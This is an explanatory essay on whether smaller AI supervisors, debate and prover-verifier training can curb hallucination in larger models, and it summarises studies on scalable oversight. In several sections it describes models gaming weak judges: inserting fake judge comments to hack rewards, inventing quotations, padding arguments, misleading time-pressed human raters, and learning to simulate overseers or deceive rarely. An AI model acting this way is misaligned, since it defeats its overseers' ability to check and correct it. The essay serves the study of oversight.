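The judge has to see that the reply defeats the argument, even if it knows nothing about embassies. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

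If the strong model never learned the capital, the best outcome is that the judge finds neither case convincing and the system declines to answer.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (fragments of words). The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge saw only a question, two possible answers and the debate. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single strong model argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

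| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |

These are large gains, but the AI judge was weaker than the debaters only because it had not read the story. The experiment therefore tests whether debate can give a judge information it lacks, not whether a small model can follow the arguments of a much larger one.

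Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B (7 billion parameters) to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Of the nine tasks, three had an article that only the debaters could read, and five had no article and covered general knowledge, science, logic, mathematics and the common falsehoods in TruthfulQA. The table compares judging a debate with answering alone.

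| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Tasks without an article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Slightly better with debate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better with debate | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

The ninth task, which combined images and text, showed no clear difference either.

Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article itself. This weakens the case for debate as a tool against hallucination. If a document with the answer exists and is short enough to read, a developer should give it to a small checker instead of having two large models debate.

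Debate beat consultancy in nearly every comparison, but consultancy is a weak baseline. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, the AI judge in earlier tests believed the lone arguer about 90% of the time. A judge that does this whether the arguer is right or wrong will score 50%, no better than chance.

A variation in the study by Kenton and colleagues resembles hallucination more closely, because the strong model defended the answer it would have given anyway. When it argued alone, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a second copy had to argue the other side, judges noticed the first copy's errors much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. On the tasks without an article, the strong model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 84%. Debate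 reduces errors only if judges score higher than that.

### What later work says about the judge

Two years of work with stronger models have not settled whether debate helps weak judges, but they have made it clearer when it does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the solver in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. The other two pairings showed no gain.

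In the successful pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. A critic can therefore lead a weak judge to do less of its own checking. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged correctly after reading one side, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases, compared with 16% to 31% when a critic was present.

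Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so developers could save money by skipping the later rounds. The same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems in a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and concluded that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for factual errors in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges answered before and after reading the debate.

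| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People started below 50% because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B (about 4 billion parameters), was more accurate than those people before the debate and less accurate than them after it. Two other small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also became less accurate, though those drops could be due to chance.

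Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to gain from the debate and could still be talked out of a correct answer.

Small judges have a poor record. Gemma 7B gained nothing in 2024, Qwen3-4B was the judge in one of the two pairings that failed in the programming tests, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. A different format may suit them better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The effect did not appear with another pair of strong models,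 so it needs to be replicated.

### Training a large model to write what a small one can check

A strong model can also show its case without an opponent, by writing out its reasoning clearly enough for a weaker reader to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team compare this to courts publishing written opinions. They trained two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The large "prover" wrote solutions, and a small "verifier", pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

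Training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role an incorrect one that does.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

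The prover's reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch of solutions to the same problem:

*R* = *c* · *v* if *v* > 0, and *R* = −1 otherwise

Here *c* is +1 if the solution fits the role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky) and −1 if it does not. A correct solution in the helpful role therefore still gets −1 if it is less convincing than average, which pushes the prover to write clearly.

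Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and the sneaky prover took longer to find ways of fooling the verifier. However, a prover rewarded only for correct answers was even more accurate. The researchers call this gap in accuracy the "legibility tax". A developer would have to accept some more wrong answers in return for answers that are easier to check.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only for correctness, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When training included the verifier, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the prover's solutions about as well as they had judged those from before training, although the prover solved many more problems. People became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions,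 but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this measurement may have had design flaws.

Unusually, a small supervisor seems to have had an advantage over a large one here. Training worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor training settings caused the problems at the extreme sizes.

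A reader who can check a solution does not have to trust the model that wrote it. That would help with hallucination, because readers can infer little about accuracy from fluent, confident wording. A solution to a school mathematics problem contains nearly everything needed to check it, but a reader cannot confirm a statement such as "Jane Austen completed the manuscript in 1797" from the sentence alone, however clearly it is written. The model would have to cite a source, and the verifier would then have to check the statement against that source, as MiniCheck and other document checkers do. Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on problems with known answers and did not test factual questions.

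### Debate as a way of improving weak labels

Debate can also help a small supervisor before it labels any data. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined it with OpenAI's 2023 set-up, using a model with 7 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion:

1. Two copies of the large model debate whether a proposed answer is correct.
2. Four copies of the small model train on true labels, and each reads its own set of debate transcripts alongside the questions.
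3. The four small models label new examples, and the researchers average their labels.
4. The large model trains on the averaged labels.

| Task | Small supervisor | Large model, ordinary weak labels | Large model, labels made with debate | Large model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
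| Everyday reasoning about a text | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On the science questions, the PGR rose from 44% to 76%, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. In the last row, even the model with true labels scored about as well as a coin toss, so the reported PGR of 70% means very little.

Much of the gain also depended on having four supervisors. With only one supervisor reading debates, the large model improved by at most 0.2 points over ordinary weak labels. Lang and colleagues did not compare their results with those of four supervisors that read no debates, so some of the benefit may come from averaging. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the large model writes several debates about every example. The results are encouraging for weak labels in general, but the large model only classified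 answers as right or wrong, as in the earlier experiments.

### When the more persuasive side is wrong

A debater wins by convincing the judge, which it can do even when it is wrong. This risk grows if developers train models to win, because training would reinforce any trick that works on a weak judge.

Khan and colleagues looked for this by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, probably because a consultant has no opponent to answer a misleading argument. The debater with the right answer also had an advantage, which grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

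The growing advantage of arguing for the truth may depend on verified quotations, however. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, arguing for the truth was again easier, but on tasks without an article the advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. Language models invent sources and details even when nobody asks them to lie, so both sides could hallucinate in a factual debate without verified evidence.

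Training models to debate has given mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report that a more elaborate form of debate failed, even though they had designed its rewards to fit the theory.

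The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to raise its reward without solving more problems, which researchers call reward hacking. It began inserting fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

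With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem. Letting the first model reply nearly restored the lost accuracy. Defences can work, but someone has to notice each trick and design against it, which is harder when nobody knows the correct answers.

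The judge in this study was weaker than the trained model, but it could solve about 67% of the problems by itself.

Another possible defence is to use several judges, like a jury. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. They told some judges to start with a correct belief about the topic and others with a false one. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while judges in the minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A jury of identical small models therefore offers little protection, and discussion may even entrench a mistake.

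People's confidence was more useful. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A system could answer those questions and abstain on the rest. It is unclear whether a small AI judge's confidence would work as well, especially if a debate can push the judge's accuracy below chance.

### From choosing an answer to ordinary use

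These studies did not show that debate or a prover-verifier game lowers hallucination in ordinary use. The judges chose between two answers, or decided whether one answer to a problem was correct. Even on TruthfulQA, they only chose between two answers. The researchers did not count false statements in chatbot answers, and the strong models usually had no option of saying "I don't know".

The amount of text the judge must read is another obstacle. Khan and colleagues allowed up to 900 words per debate. At that length, debating every claim in one of the short test biographies that MiniCheck describes would produce roughly 23,000 to 37,000 words.

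A version that needs less computation seems more promising. A strong model could criticise an answer once, quoting a source for each objection, and a small judge could check whether the quotations are real and support the objections. The strong model would find the evidence and the small one would read it, which small models do well. To test this, researchers would have to run it on ordinary questions, count how many false and true claims it removes, and compare the results with those of a small checker that has only a search engine.

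## The view that a weaker supervisor will be misled

Sceptics doubt that a small supervisor's mistakes will stay manageable, as all four arguments for using one assume. The small model has probably learned many of the same falsehoods as the large one, so it will approve them. It also falls further behind each time developers improve the large model. If developers use its verdicts as the training reward, the large model learns to produce errors that the supervisor misses.

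A developer could take one of these worries seriously and dismiss the others. Mistakes that both models share weaken supervision even when the small model only filters finished answers. Training pressure arises only when the large model is trained on the small model's verdicts.

### Mistakes that both models make

Suppose a large model answers 90% of questions correctly and a small one 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the small model would be wrong on 30% of the questions the large model gets wrong. At worst, it would be wrong on all of them. Its accuracy is 70% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the large model's errors the small model could catch.

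*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this overlap. It starts from an older formula called error consistency:

*k* = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *c* is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and *e* is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example, *e* is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. If the small model is wrong on every question that the large one gets wrong, *c* is 0.80 and *k* is about 0.41. If their mistakes are unrelated, *k* is zero. Goel and colleagues refined the formula so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. This makes sense for oversight, because a supervisor that answers Mecca when asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia can still object when the large model answers Jeddah. Their version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just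 its top choice.

They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is harmless, since a good judge should favour accurate models, which tend to resemble it. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, and they tended to be higher for smaller judges. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of the questions and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correct on 67%, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

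A large model also learns less from weak labels on tasks where its mistakes already resemble the supervisor's. Across 12 pairs of models, the correlation between this overlap and the large model's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Overlap therefore seems to explain some of the variation in gains, but not most of it.

All of these judges and supervisors worked from memory. A checker that is given a document relies less on memory, although Jev and GPT-6 Astra also made the same mistakes as each other about three times as often as chance would predict.

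### How a 20% miss rate grows

A developer might test a small supervisor on a mixed set of false claims, find that it misses 20% of them, and expect the same in use. Whether this holds depends on where the false claims come from. Suppose the supervisor misses 90% of the falsehoods that it believes itself and 10% of all others. If *s* is the share of false claims that it also believes, its miss rate is

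0.9 · *s* + 0.1 · (1 − *s*)

| Share of false claims that the supervisor also believes | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% |

The test set in this example corresponds to the first row. If the large model was trained on much the same text as the supervisor, its errors might correspond to the third row, and the supervisor would miss half of them. These rates are invented, but they show why a developer should test a supervisor on errors from the model it will supervise.

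Adding a second supervisor helps less if it tends to miss the same false claims as the first. If each supervisor misses 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Goel and colleagues also found that the problem may be growing. They sorted 130 public models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so question difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

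Sceptics can fairly cite this against having one leading model check another, but it is weaker evidence against small supervisors. The study compared models of similar ability, and a small supervisor would usually be in a different ability group from the large model it checks. Goel and colleagues expect a less accurate model to resemble a highly capable one less. A small supervisor makes more mistakes, but more of them may be mistakes the large model doesn't make. The study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers note that they found correlations but did not establish their causes.

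### Falling behind

A supervisor that is adequate for today's model may be too weak for next year's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game that a weaker overseer must win against a stronger model, and estimates how oversight changes with the capability gap between them.

The study rates models with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to win this share of games, ignoring draws:

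1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A player who is 400 Elo points behind wins about 9% of the time. But Engels' framework rates a model's skill as an overseer separately from its general ability. The overseer rating is flat while the model is too weak for the task, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the task.

The study estimated success rates for four games when the general gap is 400 points:

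| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about flaws planted in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates are for nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

The best number of steps depends on the game, because smaller steps are each more likely to succeed but more of them are needed. Suppose that overseeing is the easier role, giving the overseer a 400-point advantage, and that every step has to succeed. An overseer 400 points behind then has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single step. With one model halfway between, each step has a 76% chance and both succeed 58% of the time. With three evenly spaced models in between, each step has an 85% chance, but all four succeed only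 52% of the time.

The estimates are probably too pessimistic for hallucination, because the stronger player in each game is trying to win, whereas a model that gets the date of a manuscript wrong is usually not trying to deceive its checker. On short documents, the 8-billion-parameter FaithLens did about as well as GPT-5.2 at checking claims, so a small model may already be on the flat part of the curve for this task, where more general ability adds little. Small checkers were still well behind on financial tables and other structured data, and the sceptics' argument is stronger there.

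It is also unclear how fast the gap grows. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people can still oversee current models. Readers may need AI help with long records of a model's work, but Hubinger attributes this to the amount of work the model has done and thinks people can still understand it. But Hubinger expects oversight to get substantially harder.

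In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader argued that each new model leads the last by a larger margin. Another suggested defining the margin as the chance that the new model gives the better answer to a typical prompt. This is close to a difference in Elo score on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and the commenter's impression was that the best scores there had risen roughly in a straight line. If so, the lead of each new model over the last is not growing, but a supervisor that nobody updates still falls steadily behind. Developers can retrain a small supervisor, and small models improve as well, so the gap need not widen.

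Hubinger also sees no fundamental reason why overseeing a model's internal activity, as opposed to what it writes, must get harder as models grow. One commenter replied that models may be getting better at manipulating their own thoughts, and that using internal activity as feedback in training would make this problem worse.

### The human simulator

Even a supervisor that makes few mistakes might teach the wrong lesson. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers they know are correct.

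The system could learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person looking at the camera picture would conclude and give that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind of system a human simulator. In training, both kinds give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only if the diamond is gone but the picture still shows it in place, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

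A large model trained by a small supervisor could likewise learn to write what the supervisor would accept instead of what is true. Training on correct labels reinforces both habits equally, and training on wrong labels favours writing what the supervisor would accept, so the outcome again depends on which habit is easier to learn.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the honest habit, such as penalising complicated answers, and described a possible failure case for each. But they were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and a method that can fail in principle may still work on ordinary facts.

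Experiments on weak labels roughly test whether large models learn to copy their supervisors' errors. OpenAI found that larger models copied these errors less often than smaller ones did. Goel and colleagues looked at yes-or-no questions that the supervisor got wrong but the large model got right after training on true labels. A perfect simulator of the supervisor would have answered none of them correctly. The large models trained on weak labels answered 71.9% correctly, so they had mostly not become simulators, though their errors on the rest are a reason for caution. On questions where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the models trained on weak labels answered 42.2% correctly.

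These models had only brief fine-tuning and only chose between two options. Reinforcement learning on free text gives a model many more ways to get a high score from a supervisor, and often much more training.

Giving the checker source documents reduces the problem but does not remove it. Predicting the verdict of a checker with a good source mostly requires predicting what the source supports, which is what the developer wants the large model to do. But if the source is wrong, a large model that simulates the checker will repeat the error even if it has learned the correct answer.

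### Factuality scores that rise for the wrong reasons

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, compares weak supervision to the game of Go. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed the same tendency after playing too many games against weak opponents.

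Suppose a large model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a checker catches 80 of the false ones. Training against the checker might remove exactly those 80 and change nothing else. This would be a good result, because the share of false claims would fall from 10% to about 2.2%. But the checker's miss rate would rise from 20% to 100%, since it would miss all 20 remaining false claims, and the measured rate of hallucination would be zero. If training also encourages the kinds of false claim that the checker misses, the true rate could rise while the measured rate stays at zero.

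Researchers have measured milder versions of this problem in factuality training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that when they used an existing factuality score as the reward, models learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. To address this, they used the reward with separate parts for accuracy, detail and overall quality.

The part for detail can offset the advantage that the accuracy part gives to short answers. Suppose one answer contains 10 claims, all correct, and another contains 50 claims, of which 40 are correct. The accuracy part gives the short answer 10/11, or 0.91, and the long one 40/51, or 0.78, so training on this part alone favours the short answer. If the weight on detail is 0.1, the totals become 1.15 and 1.16, and training barely favours either. In choosing the weight, the developer therefore decides how many errors an extra fact is worth, which no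 checker can determine.

A shorter or vaguer answer isn't always a trick. A model that doesn't know when Jane Austen finished a manuscript should leave the year out. In the study by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the binary reward shortened biographies mostly by removing claims that the evidence didn't support.

In the same study, the judge without documents rewarded detail instead, and wrong claims became more common. The reward can therefore rise while a model learns to say too little, if only factuality is scored, or too much, if a judge scores general quality.

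The remedies have worked fairly well so far: rewards for detail and relevance, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and all-or-nothing scoring. But researchers designed each one for a problem they had already noticed, usually by comparing the reward with some better measure. A better measure normally exists for factual claims, because people can look them up. According to the interview summary *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that fixing such problems and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

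### Evaluators who became more convinced

The best-known measurement of training pressure used human supervisors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

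After training, the models convinced the evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and about 18 on the programming problems. The researchers had not asked for misleading answers, but they had rewarded answers for seeming good, even when those answers were wrong.

The evaluators were short of time and would presumably have caught more errors without a time limit. A small model, by contrast, can read a long passage in seconds but may not follow a difficult argument. The result therefore supports the general worry that a weaker supervisor will be misled, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with a small AI supervisor.

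Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment in mathematics produced a similar pattern with an AI judge, but adding a critic largely prevented it. In OpenAI's prover-verifier games, training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people in a hurry to judge. Training against a weak supervisor therefore does not always make answers more misleading. The outcome depends largely on whether the supervisor learns from its mistakes during training and whether another model is rewarded for pointing them out.

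### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superhuman AI, debated Irving for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. They began by taking turns stating beliefs, and the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky expected superalignment to be too hard for today's human institutions or any that closely resemble them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight, which covers methods that let weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems.

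Yudkowsky had given reasons for this pessimism in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that human raters make systematic errors that a capable system can learn to predict, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings also learns to exploit those errors. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. And if a sufficiently powerful system failed seriously, people would not survive to learn from the failure.

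Irving partly accepts this view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says that no method now in use definitely works at scale, and expects an abrupt change once models become too capable for people to supervise reliably. Evidence from today's models may not apply to those later ones. In one of Irving's examples, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

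Irving also worries about what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater may present a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. The honest debater can then say only that something seems wrong, and the judge has no good reason to believe it. This undermines the hope that refuting a falsehood is easier than defending one. The problem arose in experiments where people debated physics questions, and Irving thinks it could affect any form of scalable oversight.

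Irving hopes that a model close enough to behaving well could help supervise its successors in a way that brings them closer still. If the model starts too far from good behaviour, the same process could make each generation worse. Irving thinks researchers can learn which methods lead to which outcome by proving results in simplified settings, and that AI can speed this up because computers can check proofs. The safer methods might take two to ten times as much computation, which is one reason Irving wants AI companies to slow down now.

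*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, lists what debate would still need. Training would need to explore possible behaviours thoroughly, researchers would need to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, and the human input would need to be good. Developers would also need to keep training the system while it is in use. Even then, the plan covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous.

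Most hallucinations occur in settings of this kind. If a chatbot gives the wrong capital, someone can notice and the developer can retrain it, so Yudkowsky's point about having no second chance does not apply. The point about systematic errors still applies, because if a small supervisor always accepts claims with a certain tone or format, a large model can easily learn that error without superhuman ability. Irving's Go example supports the same conclusion, so he and Yudkowsky seem to agree on this narrower question that prolonged training against a fixed, weak supervisor is a bad idea.

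### Error and deception

Sceptics worry about two kinds of failure, which call for different precautions. One is ordinary error, in which the large model writes something false because it has learned a falsehood, misread a document or guessed. The other is deliberate deception, in which the model has settled on one answer but gives a different one to make someone believe it.

Hallucination is mostly ordinary error. A model that invents a date for an obscure composer usually has no other date to conceal. Giving in to a user who insists on Jeddah is dishonest in that the model doesn't say what it believes, but it need not be part of a plan to mislead.

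Training against a weak supervisor can favour falsehoods that look convincing even if the model has no aim of convincing anyone, much as insects evolve camouflage without intending to hide. A human simulator may likewise know the truth and write something else only because training rewarded it. Experiments also show that strong students can misbehave in areas their weak teachers know nothing about. This matters a great deal for superalignment, but it doesn't show that everyday false statements have the same cause.

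Ordinary errors are much easier to measure. Suppose a small checker has approved thousands of claims, and people look up a random sample of 200 and find six false. The share of approved claims that are false is then probably between about 1% and 6%. This estimate holds even if the checker and the large model share many mistakes, because people check the sampled claims against reliable references.

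The same sample would be unlikely to include rare, deliberate deception. If a model deceived its users in one answer out of 100,000, a sample of 200 answers would have about a 0.2% chance of including a case. An ordinary hallucination that rare would hardly matter, but a deceptive model might deceive users only when it would do the most harm.

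## Does a supervisor that knows less teach guessing or holding back?

Much ordinary hallucination is guessing. A small supervisor will often have to label or score answers to questions it can't answer itself. The large model could learn to guess more, or to decline questions it could have answered, depending on how the supervisor handles those answers.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading public model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

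Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out.

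Their more general result compares writing with classifying. Suppose we use the model's own probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid responses and random errors, and it misclassifies a share *m* of them. Its error rate when it writes is then at least

2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the largest number of valid responses to any question, *E* is the smallest number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is under 1%. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, *m* is close to one half and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

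This applies to models straight out of pretraining. Later training could in principle remove the errors, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

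Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above 0. If the test also deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%.

| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost nothing | If an error costs 1 point | If an error costs 3 points |
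|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a single model can do well at every threshold.

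### Whose limits a small model knows

A small model may be better at declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 chat models answer each of a large set of trivia questions ten times. They counted an answer as known only if all ten attempts were right, then trained each model to answer what it knew and decline the rest. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly or rightly declined on 74.8% of test questions, compared with 75.4% for the 13-billion model and 80.6% for the 70-billion model. The larger models also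 knew more of the answers, so these scores do not measure self-knowledge alone. Both findings could be true, because it is easier to recognize one's limits when one knows nothing about a subject than when one knows part of it.

To supervise the large model, though, the small model would need to know the large model's limits. It could know its own limits perfectly and still not know what the large model knows.

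### Training on facts the model lacks

The person or model that writes training answers normally knows more than the model being trained. Suppose an expert writes that an obscure composer was born in 1812, a date the large model can't get from anything it learned in pretraining. The example may teach the model to give a precise date whether or not it has one. Several researchers had made this knowledge-mismatch argument by 2023, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

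In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model, before fine-tuning, got the question wrong in all 170 answers they collected. They measured hallucination by the fine-tuned model's accuracy on other questions.

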